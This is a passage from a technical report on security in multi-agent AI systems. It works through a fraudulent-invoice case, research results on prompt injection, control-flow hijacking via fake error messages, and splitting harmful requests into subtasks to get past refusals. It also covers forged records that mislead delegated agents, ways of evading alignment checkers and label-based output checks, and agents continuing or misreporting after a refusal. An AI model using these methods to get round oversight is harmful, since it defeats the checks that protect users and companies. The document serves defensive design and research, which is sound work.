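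"Removing the relation" can mean cutting a link between agents, which shows whether the harm passes through that link, or merging the agents into one, which shows whether dividing the work made things worse. Zhu also tested a single agent, which broke policy in 0.7% of cases and completed 93.2% of harmless tasks. This does not prove that one agent is safer, because the single agent had different information and received no recommendation from another agent. A designer should record which comparison produced a classification, because the two comparisons can lead to different classifications. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found that most lacked a comparison suited to the threat.

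### A hostile invoice from arrival to payment

A fraudster learns that the company has ordered €8,400 of furniture from a regular supplier. The fraudster emails an invoice in the supplier's name with the right order number and amount but a different bank account. The attached PDF also contains a one-line note, supposedly from the finance department, asking for the register to be updated.

The mail reader reports the new account and adds that the register needs updating. The orchestrator turns this into a task for the records agent, which replaces the old account number. The reviewer finds that the order exists, the amount is right and the account matches the register, so it approves the invoice. The payments agent then sends €8,400 to the fraudster, even though each agent has stayed within its own permissions.

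The table gives the likely classification of each step and a test that could confirm it.

| Step | Interaction point | Likely kind | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail reader treats the planted note as a task | Admission | Inherited | Give the mail reader the same invoice when it works alone |
| The orchestrator accepts the report as a colleague's request | Message transfer | Amplified | Give the orchestrator the PDF directly and see whether it orders the change less often |
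| The records agent changes the account | Authority transfer | Composition-induced | Cut the route from the mail reader to the records agent and see whether the change disappears |
| The false account stays in the register | State propagation | Amplified | Restore the register after each invoice and count later errors |
| The reviewer approves the invoice | Collective commitment | Structurally multi-agent | Keep the reviewer but show it the account listed before the invoice arrived |
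| The payments agent sends the money | Authority transfer | Composition-induced | Try the changed account and the approval separately, then together |

The results may change these labels. If the orchestrator obeys the PDF as often as it obeys the mail reader's report, passing the message between agents adds no risk, and the threat at that step is inherited. At the next step, a single agent that could both read mail and edit the register might make the same change. The threat would still be composition-induced, because it comes from combining those two abilities, but splitting the work between agents would not have caused it.

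The false account can do damage after the first payment. If the real supplier's next invoice shows the old account, the reviewer will probably reject it. If that invoice omits the account, the money may go to the fraudster again. Chu gives a similar hypothetical case in which text in a customer's PDF enters a help-desk agent's memory and leads it to approve a fraudulent $2,000 refund six weeks later. The logs show a routine ticket and then a routine refund.

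The reviewer's approval is the step a designer is most likely to overlook, because the reviewer does its job correctly. It compares the account on the invoice with the account in the register, but both now come from the same PDF. A second reviewer that read the same register would probably approve the invoice too. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, attacks that corrupted information shared by several agents succeeded in 71% of undefended runs on average, compared with 58% for attacks that compromised one specialist.

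Signing messages would not solve this, because a compromised agent can validly sign a false claim, as *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* notes. The reviewer needs a source that the invoice cannot change, such as the account number an employee confirmed by phone.

The four-way test works well at the final step. Without approval, no money leaves, whether or not the false account is present. Approval alone sends the money to the real supplier. The money goes to the fraudster only when the false account and the approval are both present.

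A team can also test the steps in sequence. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) does this for an imagined trading system, treating each step as a separate attack and then chaining them. A web page makes a research agent write a misleading report, which leads a trading agent to buy shares. For the invoice system, suppose the mail reader passes on the planted request in 50% of attempts and the orchestrator acts on 40% of such reports. The attack then gets through both steps in 20% of attempts. This holds only if the team measured the 40% on reports the mail reader wrote, since a tester's report might be more or less persuasive.

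Monitoring each agent separately would show five routine actions. To prevent the loss, a monitor has to link the account change to the invoice that caused it before the payment is sent. Someone also has to restore the register afterwards, which is why Yang and colleagues include recovery in their five-part description of defences.

### How much of this is prompt injection?

A sceptic could argue that all these threats are prompt injection. The ServiceNow attack and the hostile invoice both begin with planted text, and in a survey of 116 papers, Chu attributes every attack on agents' tools to agents using what tools return without marking how far to trust it. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) treats the step from one agent to another as one of five attack paths and describes it as an extension of older risks from untrusted input. On this view, designers should concentrate on the input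 and worry less about the connections.

If agents never mistook outside text for an instruction, many attacks through admission, propagation and delegation would stop, including control-flow hijacking, in which planted text steers agents towards a privileged tool. The objection is therefore largely right about how these attacks begin. But no one can build such agents yet, so designers still have to limit what a successful injection can reach.

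The hostile invoice could work even without an injection. Suppose the fraudster leaves out the planted note and the mail reader accurately reports the new account as information. If the orchestrator has a standing rule to keep the register current, it will order the same change. This is ordinary invoice fraud, and better separation of instructions from data would not stop it.

The objection fails most clearly for coordination. Truthful reports that contain no instructions can still lead a group to a false conclusion, and compromised agents can vote together. Three colluding agents out of seven would exceed the limit for Byzantine fault tolerance even if every agent resisted prompt injection perfectly. Chu also treats coordination failures as a property of the connections.

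Some routing attacks don't require persuading an agent of anything, because someone who controls the infrastructure can redirect or drop a message. An injected instruction can make an agent leak a secret, but someone can also uncover the secret by combining several permitted answers. Planted text can tie up shared resources by starting a blocking behaviour that spreads, but a flood of genuine invoices could also overload the reviewer without any planted text.

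It is harder to tell whether one agent can steer another, because a language model has no firm boundary between accepting an argument and following an instruction. An agent that keeps arguing for faster approvals, for example, may change the reviewer's behaviour without giving it an order.

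## Choosing roles, topology and what each agent can see

A designer chooses most of the connections on a system map. The designer decides whether to use more than one agent, how to divide the work, who can write to whom and how much of the task each agent can read. These choices can change how often a system carries out a harmful request, even if the underlying model stays the same.

### One agent or several

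A task suits several agents if its parts depend little on each other. Several agents can easily split the work of checking fifty suppliers' addresses, but not the work of rewriting a contract, because a change to one clause can affect all the others. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports experiments in which delegation tended to help with loosely linked subtasks, while a single agent often did better on tightly linked ones. Adding more agents or more levels of delegation did not reliably help.

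Designers can also split a role for security, to keep authority away from an agent that reads untrusted text. The split fails if that agent can get another agent to use the authority for it, as happened at ServiceNow. A split that separates neither subtasks nor authority, such as one agent for typing and another for clicking, adds hand-offs without making the system safer.

### Roles

Hagag and colleagues tested splits of this kind by giving harmful tasks written for single agents to 13 arrangements: a single agent, six stars with different roles, a chain, a mesh, and four versions of the star and mesh with more memory. The tasks included 100 browser tasks (such as phishing and fraud on mock websites), 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 tasks on a desktop computer. The attacker was a user who typed in the harmful request.

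In each attempt, the system refused while planning, refused after delegating, took some harmful action without finishing the task, or completed it. The table shows how often GPT-4o completed harmful tasks and how often it succeeded at 42 harmless browser tasks.

| Arrangement | Browser, harmful | Browser, harmless | Code, harmful | Desktop, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
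| Orchestrator gives one executor a general goal | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator gives one executor a detailed plan | 5.0% | 92.9% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator directs one executor step by step | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Star with two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star with three specialists | 27.0% | 97.6% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
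| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On browser tasks, using a single executor made the system no more dangerous. The risk jumped when one specialist clicked and filled in forms while another scrolled and navigated. Hagag and colleagues conclude that this split made the system both more capable and more vulnerable. The evidence for "more capable" is thin, because the completion rates of 92.9% and 95.2% differ by only one task (39 and 40 out of 42). But the result shows that a team could test ordinary performance thoroughly without detecting the extra risk.

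On coding tasks, every multi-agent arrangement completed more harmful tasks than the single agent, although specialists often refused work the orchestrator had delegated (in up to 38.8% of tasks). An agent asked to write malicious code is more likely to recognise the harm than one asked to press a button.

The desktop results are weak evidence because the counts are small. The rise from 4.5% to 9.1% is from two tasks to four, and GPT-4o completed at most one of the 50 harmless desktop tasks in any arrangement. Differences of a few percentage points elsewhere are also uncertain, because language models judged the outcomes. After an earlier round of corrections, the researchers spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7% of the judgments. They corrected those, but the unchecked logs probably contain similar errors.

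The choice of model mattered at least as much as the roles. With two specialists, harmful completion on browser tasks rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. No division of roles raised Claude Sonnet 4 above 7% or GPT-5.4 above 3%.

The figure for GPT-5.4 is less reassuring when unfinished attempts are included. When its orchestrator gave one executor a detailed plan, the system took at least one harmful action in 28% of browser tasks, compared with 3% for a single agent. For GPT-4o, the same arrangement reduced that share from 24% to 7%. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed five of the 44 harmful tasks as a single agent, seven with one executor and three with four specialists.

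### Topology and memory

For GPT-4o on browser tasks, the star was the riskiest topology, at 31%, and the mesh was the safest, at 7%. On coding tasks, the chain was by far the riskiest, at 42.5%. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in that order, and refusals at the planning stage fell to 8.1%, from 84.4% for a single agent. Hagag and colleagues suspect that a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification after it has passed through a design step.

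They also suggest that the mesh did well in the browser because each of its agents could see the full goal and refuse independently. This is plausible, but the comparison changed more than the links between agents, because the star had an orchestrator in addition to the four specialists that all three designs shared. Yang and colleagues warn that architectural changes often alter several things at once. The gap between 31% and 7% may therefore come from which agents read the request rather than which agents could message each other. Topology also affects how far an injected instruction spreads, which a test with a malicious user can't measure.

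To test memory, Hagag and colleagues compared three levels of visibility in a star and a mesh in each of the three environments. Agents had private memory, could also see their own earlier reasoning, or could see everything that all agents had done and thought. More visibility consistently reduced harmful completion in only one of the six settings, the mesh on code, where the rate fell from 20.6% to 19.4% and then 15.0%. It consistently increased harmful completion in the star on code (17.5% to 23.8%) and in the mesh on the desktop, although the desktop increase was only from six tasks to eight. They found no real effect in the other three settings.

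Shared memory can still be worth adding to help agents coordinate. It raised the browser mesh's success on harmless tasks from 34 to 41 out of 42, while completion of harmful tasks barely changed, so designers shouldn't count it as a safeguard against misuse.

### Why no agent stops the task

In the star topology, the software starts each specialist with an empty context and adds only the orchestrator's latest instruction. The agent that fills in a phishing email, for example, is never told that the vendor it is writing as is fake.

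The specialists comply because they see too little of the request to judge it, but the orchestrator had read all of it. With two specialists, GPT-4o refused at the planning stage in 40% of browser tasks, compared with 75% when it worked alone and 94% when it passed a general goal to one executor. This is probably because the orchestrator's prompt told it to pick the next specialist and write a specific instruction. None of the prompts mentioned safety. Hagag and colleagues call the result a responsibility gap, in which the orchestrator divides the work without judging it and the specialists are unable to judge it. They did not test an orchestrator told to judge the task first, so it is unknown how much that would help.

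Newer models still miss harm when a task is split into pieces. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven agents 253 harmful tasks, first whole and then as a series of subtasks, clearing the agent's conversation history after each subtask. Six of the seven, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, these six refused at some point in only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. The share of attacks they completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%.

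These rates are probably higher than an ordinary orchestrator would produce, because the model that divided the tasks was trying to hide the harm. Filters would not have helped much, since three models built to detect harmful requests each rated about 97% of the pieces as harmless. The result also suggests that GPT-5.4's good record is fragile. In the browser stars with specialists, its orchestrator refused 91% to 97% of harmful tasks at the outset, leaving its specialists little to refuse. A user who splits the task before submitting it bypasses that protection.

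An attacker can also split harm between a user's request and a compromised agent, as in the two-part attack by Arif and colleagues. The attack works only if the system routes the right part of the request to that agent. Before the researchers optimised the attack, the two halves together succeeded in 23% to 33% of attempts on average, depending on the model. The most vulnerable topology again differed between models. Optimisation raised the average to at least 60% and made filters much worse at detecting the attack. The researchers partly optimised the router's preference for the compromised agent, although they assume that the attacker cannot change the routing. An attacker who could not influence the router's preference would probably succeed less often.

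Checking the whole plan can catch policy violations that checks on individual subtasks miss. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026) describes an insider with valid credentials who submits one request and does nothing more. In ten of 14 business scenarios, the orchestrator produced a plan that broke policy, even though each subtask passed six kinds of classifier. Tracking how information would flow through the plan, combined with checking the plan's overall intent, caught all ten violations with no false alarms. This check runs at the right time, after the plan is complete and before any agent starts work, but ten cases are too few to predict how well it would perform in a company.

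### Refusals that the system ignores

Recognising harm is useless if the system carries on. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared a single GPT-4o agent with five multi-agent systems built on existing frameworks. Three had an orchestrator, and in the other two the agents handed tasks to each other as peers. The tests covered running harmful code, following a harmful instruction added to an ordinary request, misusing websites and misusing other tools. The table shows the share of harmful tasks each system completed.

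| System | Harmful code | Added instruction | Websites | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, with orchestrator | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, with orchestrator | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, with orchestrator | 69.8% | 70.7% | No result | 20.5% |
| Swarm, peers | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| LangGraph, peers | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

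The multi-agent systems did better than the single agent in 12 of the 19 comparisons, whereas Hagag and colleagues found most of their multi-agent arrangements more vulnerable. One of the 12 is doubtful because the outcomes for OpenAI Agents on other tools add up to 113%. Some of the other 11 may look better only because the systems were less capable. The peer version of LangGraph tried and failed to complete 41% of the harmful code tasks, and Arora and colleagues did not measure success on harmless tasks, so it is unclear whether it failed at ordinary work too.

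For the three systems with an orchestrator, they also recorded which agent refused and whether the others stopped. When Magentic-One's planner refused to write a plan, the software had no rule for ending the task, so it called the other agents anyway. On the tests of other tools, refusals by those agents stopped 52% of the tasks, while the planner's refusal stopped 3%. In LangGraph and OpenAI Agents, a refusal at the planning stage ended 79% and 87% of the same tasks. But on the tests with an added instruction, in 44% of cases OpenAI Agents continued after the planner had refused or issued a warning.

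Arora and colleagues blame Magentic-One's results on website tasks partly on tiny instructions such as "click button", which hide the purpose of the task. No agent objected in 66% of its website tasks, compared with 30% in LangGraph, where specialists receive larger subtasks. But most of this gap comes from the orchestrators, since LangGraph's stopped 52% of the tasks and Magentic-One's stopped 3%. Of the tasks that got past the orchestrator, specialists stopped about a third in both systems. LangGraph's specialists may have faced harder cases, because their orchestrator had already removed the obvious ones, so tiny instructions could still be part of the cause, though these figures don't establish that.

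Which agent refuses can also depend on the model. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, Magentic-One's planner stopped none of the tasks with other tools, while its specialists stopped 82%.

### What the deciding agent needs to read

An agent that relies on another agent's report may be unable to spot a forgery that it would have noticed in the original file. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this in Claude Code and Codex, two coding products in which an agent can delegate to others. The agents answered questions about fictional events from a store of files, some of which were forged. Most of the forgeries had two clues: they were older than the record they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

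One test used a forged note in which a senior archivist appeared to correct the record. Claude Opus 5 accepted the false answer to one of 180 questions when it read the files itself, 20 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read them for it, and none when another copy of Opus 5 did. With five forged documents that supported each other, it accepted one false answer when it read the files itself and 75 when Haiku read them. In Codex, with the archivist's note, GPT-5.6-sol never accepted the false answer when it worked alone, but accepted it 44 times when it relied on a weaker model.

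The title overstates the case. With the five documents, Haiku working alone accepted 136 false answers, so the strong orchestrator corrected many of its errors. If a forgery contained neither clue, the strong models accepted almost all the false answers even when they read the files themselves. So delegating to a weaker reader matters most when a forgery would fool that reader but not the orchestrator.

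Access to the original record largely solved the problem in these tests. In a simulation, five different agents that combined reports from workers misled by an attacker gave the wrong answer about 96% of the time. When they also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 attempts. In a smaller test on a real product, a warning that the files might be unreliable reduced failures from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

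This conflicts with the defence against prompt injection, which keeps powerful agents away from untrusted text. A designer can resolve much of the conflict by giving the original to an agent that can reject an action but can't carry it out.

### Making the choices for the invoice system

The invoice system should keep the mail reader separate because it opens strangers' attachments, and the reviewer separate because it shouldn't be able to edit the register it checks invoices against. There is no reason to divide the payments agent into one that fills in the bank's form and another that submits it. Routine invoices may not need the orchestrator either. They always go through the same steps, so ordinary software could pass the supplier, amount and account from one agent to the next. Then no agent that reads the planted note in the fraudster's PDF could turn it into a task for the records agent.

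Now suppose the attacker is a dishonest finance employee who asks the orchestrator, in one request, to add a new supplier, record an order for €9,600 and pay the attached invoice. The records agent sees two routine entries. The reviewer finds that the invoice matches the register, and the payments agent receives an approved invoice below its €10,000 limit. Only the orchestrator can see that the same person provided the supplier's account, the order and the invoice.

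The reviewer should therefore receive the original request, the requester's name and any recent changes to the supplier's entry. This review still fails if the employee makes three separate requests on different days. The company can cover that case by using software to enforce an old accounting rule that whoever adds a supplier cannot also order from it.

The reviewer should also read the original invoice, while the records and payments agents receive only fixed fields. A planted instruction could then trick the reviewer into approving a bad invoice, but not into changing an account or sending money itself. The payment software still has to check the account against the account number an employee confirmed by phone. If the other agents rely on the mail reader's reports, the mail reader is one of the worst places to use a cheap model, even though it is tempting to save money there because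 it processes the most text.

A refusal should bind at two points. The orchestrator should judge the whole plan before assigning any work, and the software should end the task if the orchestrator refuses or produces no plan. Later, if the reviewer rejects an invoice, the orchestrator should not be able to rephrase the request or send it to another reviewer. The payment tool should require an approval for that exact invoice, amount and account, and only a person should be able to override a rejection. However, mistaken refusals will delay genuine payments, and an outsider who learns how to trigger them could hold up a supplier's money.

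The company cannot tell from any of the published rankings whether this design is safer than a single agent. The safest topology changed with the task and the model, and Hagag and colleagues did not test injected content, hostile agents or added safeguards such as these. The company needs to run both designs on the same harmful and harmless requests, and repeat the comparison when it changes a model. It should count partial harm too, because a false account in the register is dangerous before any money moves. Small tests will be misleading, since reliably telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one takes roughly 400 harmful requests per design.

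## Passing authority from one agent to another

Denying the mail-reading agent access to the company's money helps only if that agent cannot get another agent to spend it. Whether it can depends on how agents pass authority to each other and whether the agent that carries out a request can identify where it originated.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where Tymshare kept its billing file. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

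The compiler held two kinds of authority, the user's and its own, and nothing in the request limited it to the user's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a resource that also carries the permission to use it. The user then gives the compiler an open file instead of a file name, and can only give it files they could already write to.

At ServiceNow, the records agent was the confused deputy. Longer chains make the problem worse because each agent usually receives only the request from the agent before it. Yang and colleagues use the term "transitive authorisation failure" for a series of valid hand-offs that loses a request's origin, purpose or scope.

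### Control-flow hijacking

Control flow is the order in which a system's agents and tools act. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that a web page or file can change that order and send work to an agent of the attacker's choosing. The attack goes as follows:

1. A user asks the system to open a page or file that an attacker has prepared.
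2. The orchestrator gives the job to an agent that reads content.
3. The content imitates a technical error, and the apparent remedy is to run a program.
4. The reading agent returns the error as the result of its work.
5. The orchestrator takes it for a colleague's report of a real obstacle, changes its plan and calls an agent that runs code.
6. That agent runs the attacker's program with the user's permissions.

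The orchestrator is behaving as its designers intended, since recovering from errors is a large part of its job. But it mistakenly treats text from an untrusted source as information about the state of the task.

Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen (with three ways of choosing the next agent), Crew AI and MetaGPT. They counted an attempt as successful if the system ran the attacker's program, which they had replaced with a harmless marker. The table shows the results for a web page that leads the system to download the program. Each figure covers 60 runs, ten for each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three fake errors.

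| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, simpler orchestrator | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed rotation | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives averages of 45% to 64% for this attack, but its figures for each model average between 49% and 77%. The averages for AutoGen appear to be swapped with those for an attack that uses local files. Both ranges are high for an attack that needs only a visit to a web page. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a post from the security company Trail of Bits, accompanied more working demonstrations.

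The models' refusals and warnings did little to stop the attacks. When a user openly asked for such a program, GPT-4o refused in 72% of attempts and never ran one. In one AutoGen run, however, an agent refused to write malicious code, so the agent that reads files wrote some, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent added warnings to the attacker's program but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the coding agent to run it.

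The fake errors resemble prompt injection, because they are also untrusted text that leads an agent to act. Triedman and colleagues consider them a different threat because three known injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of attempts, but the fake errors may have worked better simply because they were more convincing. The researchers did not test them on a single agent with the same tools, so the figures do not show how much of the danger comes from dividing the work among agents. All four models are now old, and current ones may resist these particular errors.

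### Checking each step or fixing the route beforehand

One defence is an alignment check, in which a language model judges whether each proposed step relates to the user's request and is likely to advance it. Jha and colleagues got past such defences, including LlamaFirewall, even when an advanced model did the checking (*Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025).

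If a file will not open, getting it open does advance the user's request, so the attacker's step can pass even when the checker applies its test correctly. A stricter checker would also block genuine recoveries from errors. Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness conflict here, and that vague definitions of "alignment" make the conflict worse. The checker also receives only part of the history. It may be given the orchestrator's new plan without any record that the reported obstacle came from a stranger's web page.

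Their alternative, ControlValve, borrows from control-flow integrity, an established defence that restricts a running program to paths its designers intended. ControlValve first generates a graph of permitted control flows, which determines which agent may follow which. It also generates a rule for each call to an agent, stating when that call is acceptable, without using examples of past attacks. It enforces both the graph and the rules while the system runs.

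For a request to summarise a web page, the graph might go from the orchestrator to the reading agent and back, then end. A fake error could still fool the orchestrator, but its call to the code-running agent would fail because the graph contains no such step. If the task requires running code, a rule could restrict the code-running agent to a program the user supplied.

The graph is stronger than rules about circumstances because ordinary software can check whether one agent may follow another. A rule about circumstances may need a language model to interpret it, and an attacker can try to fool that model too. The graph must exist before any agent reads outside content, or the attacker could influence what goes into it.

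A fixed order of agents gives this protection only if it leaves out agents that the task does not need. When AutoGen's agents took turns in a fixed rotation, there was no orchestrator to mislead, but the attack succeeded more often than with either AutoGen orchestrator because the code-running agent got a turn in every task.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines control-flow integrity for agents more generally. The user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, must determine the plan, and the system must keep to it. CaMeL, an earlier design for a single agent, meets this definition. A planning model that never sees untrusted data writes a short program, and the agent follows it. Untrusted data can affect which branch runs but cannot add one.

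A simpler measure is to take tools away. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a "fence", which revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. In a test case from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, a bill contains an instruction for a banking agent to pay the attacker as well. A fence that revokes the payment tool prevents this. But designers have to look for ways around a fence. In another case, revoking the approval to run commands was useless because the agent could still edit the settings that granted it.

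### Permissions that can only shrink

Limiting the route does not limit what each agent may do on its turn. Least privilege should therefore apply to each task as well as to each agent's job. A payments agent that can pay any supplier up to €10,000 does not need that power to pay one €300 invoice.

Existing login systems make it difficult to pass authority from one agent to another. Many companies use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an application act on a user's behalf without knowing their password. The application receives a token, and in the most common form, anyone who holds the token can use it. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that companies that apply unmodified OAuth to agents either let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a long-lived key with broad permissions. Either way, the service receiving a request cannot tell which agent made it or why.

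A scope is the set of actions that a token permits. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope should be a subset of the old one, so *Sᵢ₊₁* ⊆ *Sᵢ*, where *S₀* is the scope the user granted and *Sᵢ* is the scope after hand-off *i*. No agent in the chain can then do anything the user did not permit, however long the chain is. Software outside the agents has to enforce this rule, since a hijacked orchestrator would grant a wider scope.

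Each delegation also needs a record that connects it to the user's request. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a user-signed token that refers to both the user's identity and the agent's. The token includes conditions such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether someone has revoked it.

Expiry matters because agents can leave work half finished. If an employee asks for a payment on Monday and the orchestrator gets stuck, nobody should be able to use that permission on Friday. Revocation covers the time between discovering a problem and the token's expiry. Revoking a token should also cancel every token further down the chain. It cannot bring back money already sent, and Yang and colleagues point out that it may not recover credentials or data that agents have already passed on.

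### Agentic JWT and SentinelAgent

Two proposals combine several of these rules. They differ mainly in what they take the user's intent to be.

*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) extends the JSON Web Token, a signed piece of data that services commonly use to check permissions. Each agent has its own identity, calculated from its prompt, tools and settings. Before the agent calls an outside service, a software library recalculates this identity and requests a token from the company's identity provider. The provider checks that the agent is unchanged, that the chain of delegation is intact and that the call belongs to a workflow the company registered in advance. The token is valid for one agent and one step of that workflow, and the agent needs a private key to use it, so another agent could not use a stolen copy.

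An injected instruction can leave all of these things unchanged, because the agent's identity comes from its prompt template and the injection arrives in the material that fills the template. Goswami acknowledges that legitimate material is hard to distinguish from an injection and that the design needs testing in more real-world situations. He reports that a prototype with four agents blocked every threat he tried, but leaves the full results for a later publication. He has since submitted a revised version, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is an informational draft that expires on 29 December 2026.

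*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) puts a central authority service between the agents. The service issues every token. Each token contains the permitted actions, the purpose of the subtask, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the previous token, so an investigator can trace any action back to the person who started it. The service refuses any delegation that would widen the scope. It also compares the subtask with the original request, allows only listed calls to outside systems and accepts only listed types of output. For high-risk actions such as deleting records, the agent must check with the service each time, so revocation takes effect at once. For medium-risk actions, the agent checks at intervals, so it could continue after a revocation until the next check.

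| | Agentic JWT | SentinelAgent |
|---|---|---|
| What represents the user's intent | A workflow step registered in advance | The wording of the original request |
| Main limit on an agent | One token for each agent and step | A scope that shrinks, plus a list of permitted calls |
| What the designer has to trust | The identity provider, the library inside every agent's process and the registered workflows | The authority service, its lists and at least one agent in the chain |
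| What an attacker can still do | Misuse a step that the workflow contains | Misuse a permitted call and return a permitted type of output |

Patil tested SentinelAgent on 516 simulated scenarios, 150 of them attacks. It stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate requests. These results are less impressive than they sound, because Patil wrote the scenarios himself and, by his own account, constructed the attacks so that at least one of the checks could catch them. The list of permitted calls stopped 130 attacks, and the check on outputs stopped the other 20. The output check relied on labels attached to the simulated outputs, so a compromised agent could evade it by labeling a forbidden profile of a person as an ordinary summary.

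The comparison with the user's intent added nothing to the total. It caught only 13% of attacks when used alone against carefully reworded requests. It is also easy to evade, because the service overrules the model's finding that a subtask contradicts the original request if the description includes a harmless word such as "verify" and no banned ones. Designers should treat this check as an early warning and rely on the scopes and permitted calls for protection.

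*HDP* (2026) defines a signed record of who delegated what, with a maximum number of hand-offs, but deliberately leaves enforcing permissions to other software. The record would help someone investigate a fraud but would not prevent it. *AIP* (2026) puts policies in a token that each agent in a chain can extend. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that others could verify.

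A company that owns all its agents does not need a new format. It can store each task's scope and expiry time in a database that the agents cannot edit, and have every tool check the database before acting. Shared formats matter more when the agents have different owners, who also need a way to identify the agent they are dealing with.

### Shrinking permissions in the invoice system

Suppose a finance employee asks the orchestrator to check and pay an €8,400 furniture invoice, and the orchestrator passes the task along a chain of agents. The last agent may take an action only if every scope along the chain allows it.

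| Source of the limit | Actions | Supplier | Maximum | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's role | Read and edit the register, pay | Any | €50,000 | Never |
| The employee's request | Read the register, pay | Furniture supplier | €10,000 | 6 p.m. |
| The orchestrator's task for the payments agent | Pay once | Furniture supplier | €8,400 | 3 p.m. |
| The payments agent's own permissions | Read the register, pay | Any in the register | €10,000 | Never |
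| **Intersection** | Pay once | Furniture supplier | €8,400 | 3 p.m. |

Suppose the fraudster's planted note leads the orchestrator to ask the records agent to change a bank account. The records agent has permission to edit the register, which was enough in the original design. Under the new rule, the software also checks the employee's request, which covers only reading and paying. Editing is outside the intersection of the agent's permissions and the request, so the software refuses the change.

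This protection disappears if the employee's request has to include editing the register, because every action in the fraud can then be inside its intersection. Suppose every Monday the employee asks the orchestrator to update the register from suppliers' emails. The fraudster no longer needs the planted note, because the account number on the invoice goes into the register as a routine update. On Tuesday the employee asks for the invoice to be paid, and the payments agent sends €8,400 to the account in the register.

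In Patil's design, when two chains share data and one changes something the other depends on, the authority service checks the dependent chain's scope and purpose again. Here it would find nothing wrong, because paying the furniture supplier is still what the employee asked for.

Fixing the route beforehand would not help either, because the agents follow the plan exactly on both days. Monday's plan is to read emails and then edit the register, and Tuesday's is to read the register, review the invoice and pay. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this a data-flow attack, in which the attacker cannot alter the plan but supplies data that the plan uses. A fixed route would be more useful if the employee had asked for both jobs at once, since it could then require a person's approval whenever a payment follows a change of account.

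The company needs to track the provenance of each account number. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) includes the condition that data passed to a tool must satisfy rules about where it came from. The requirement that an employee confirm account numbers by phone is such a rule. To enforce it, the company should add a field to the register for the source of each account number. Software should fill in this field, and no agent should be able to edit it. If the records agent wrote the field, it might drop the source or copy a false one from the invoice. Only an employee's own login should be able to mark the number as confirmed.

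The same paper also requires that an agent's decision not be affected by irrelevant manipulation in the material. The reviewer, for example, could approve an inflated invoice because it is persuasively worded. Neither a scope nor a record of origin prevents this, because the reviewer is authorized to approve invoices and has a record of where this one came from.

### Agents that create other agents

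When an agent creates a helper, the helper often receives all of its creator's authority. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested this in command-line coding tools, including Codex CLI and Claude Code. In all 45 runs, a new agent could write files outside its workspace if and only if its parent could. The new agent could also put a false sender label in the report it returned, so a parent that relies on labels in the text could mistake one agent's work for another's.

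Such agents can also be hard to stop. In the same tests, the tools could not reliably list or stop background tasks. A designer who plans to revoke a parent's authority should therefore cancel the children's credentials directly instead of relying on a command that stops the parent's tasks.

Inherited memory can also spread injected instructions between agents. *When Child Inherits* (2026) examines OpenClaw, a framework in which a new agent can receive its parent's chat history, tool settings and login profiles. If the history contains an injected instruction, it passes to the child and to any agent the child creates in the same way. Giving the child only the history its task requires stops the spread if that history doesn't include the instruction. The designer has to restrict the inherited logins separately.

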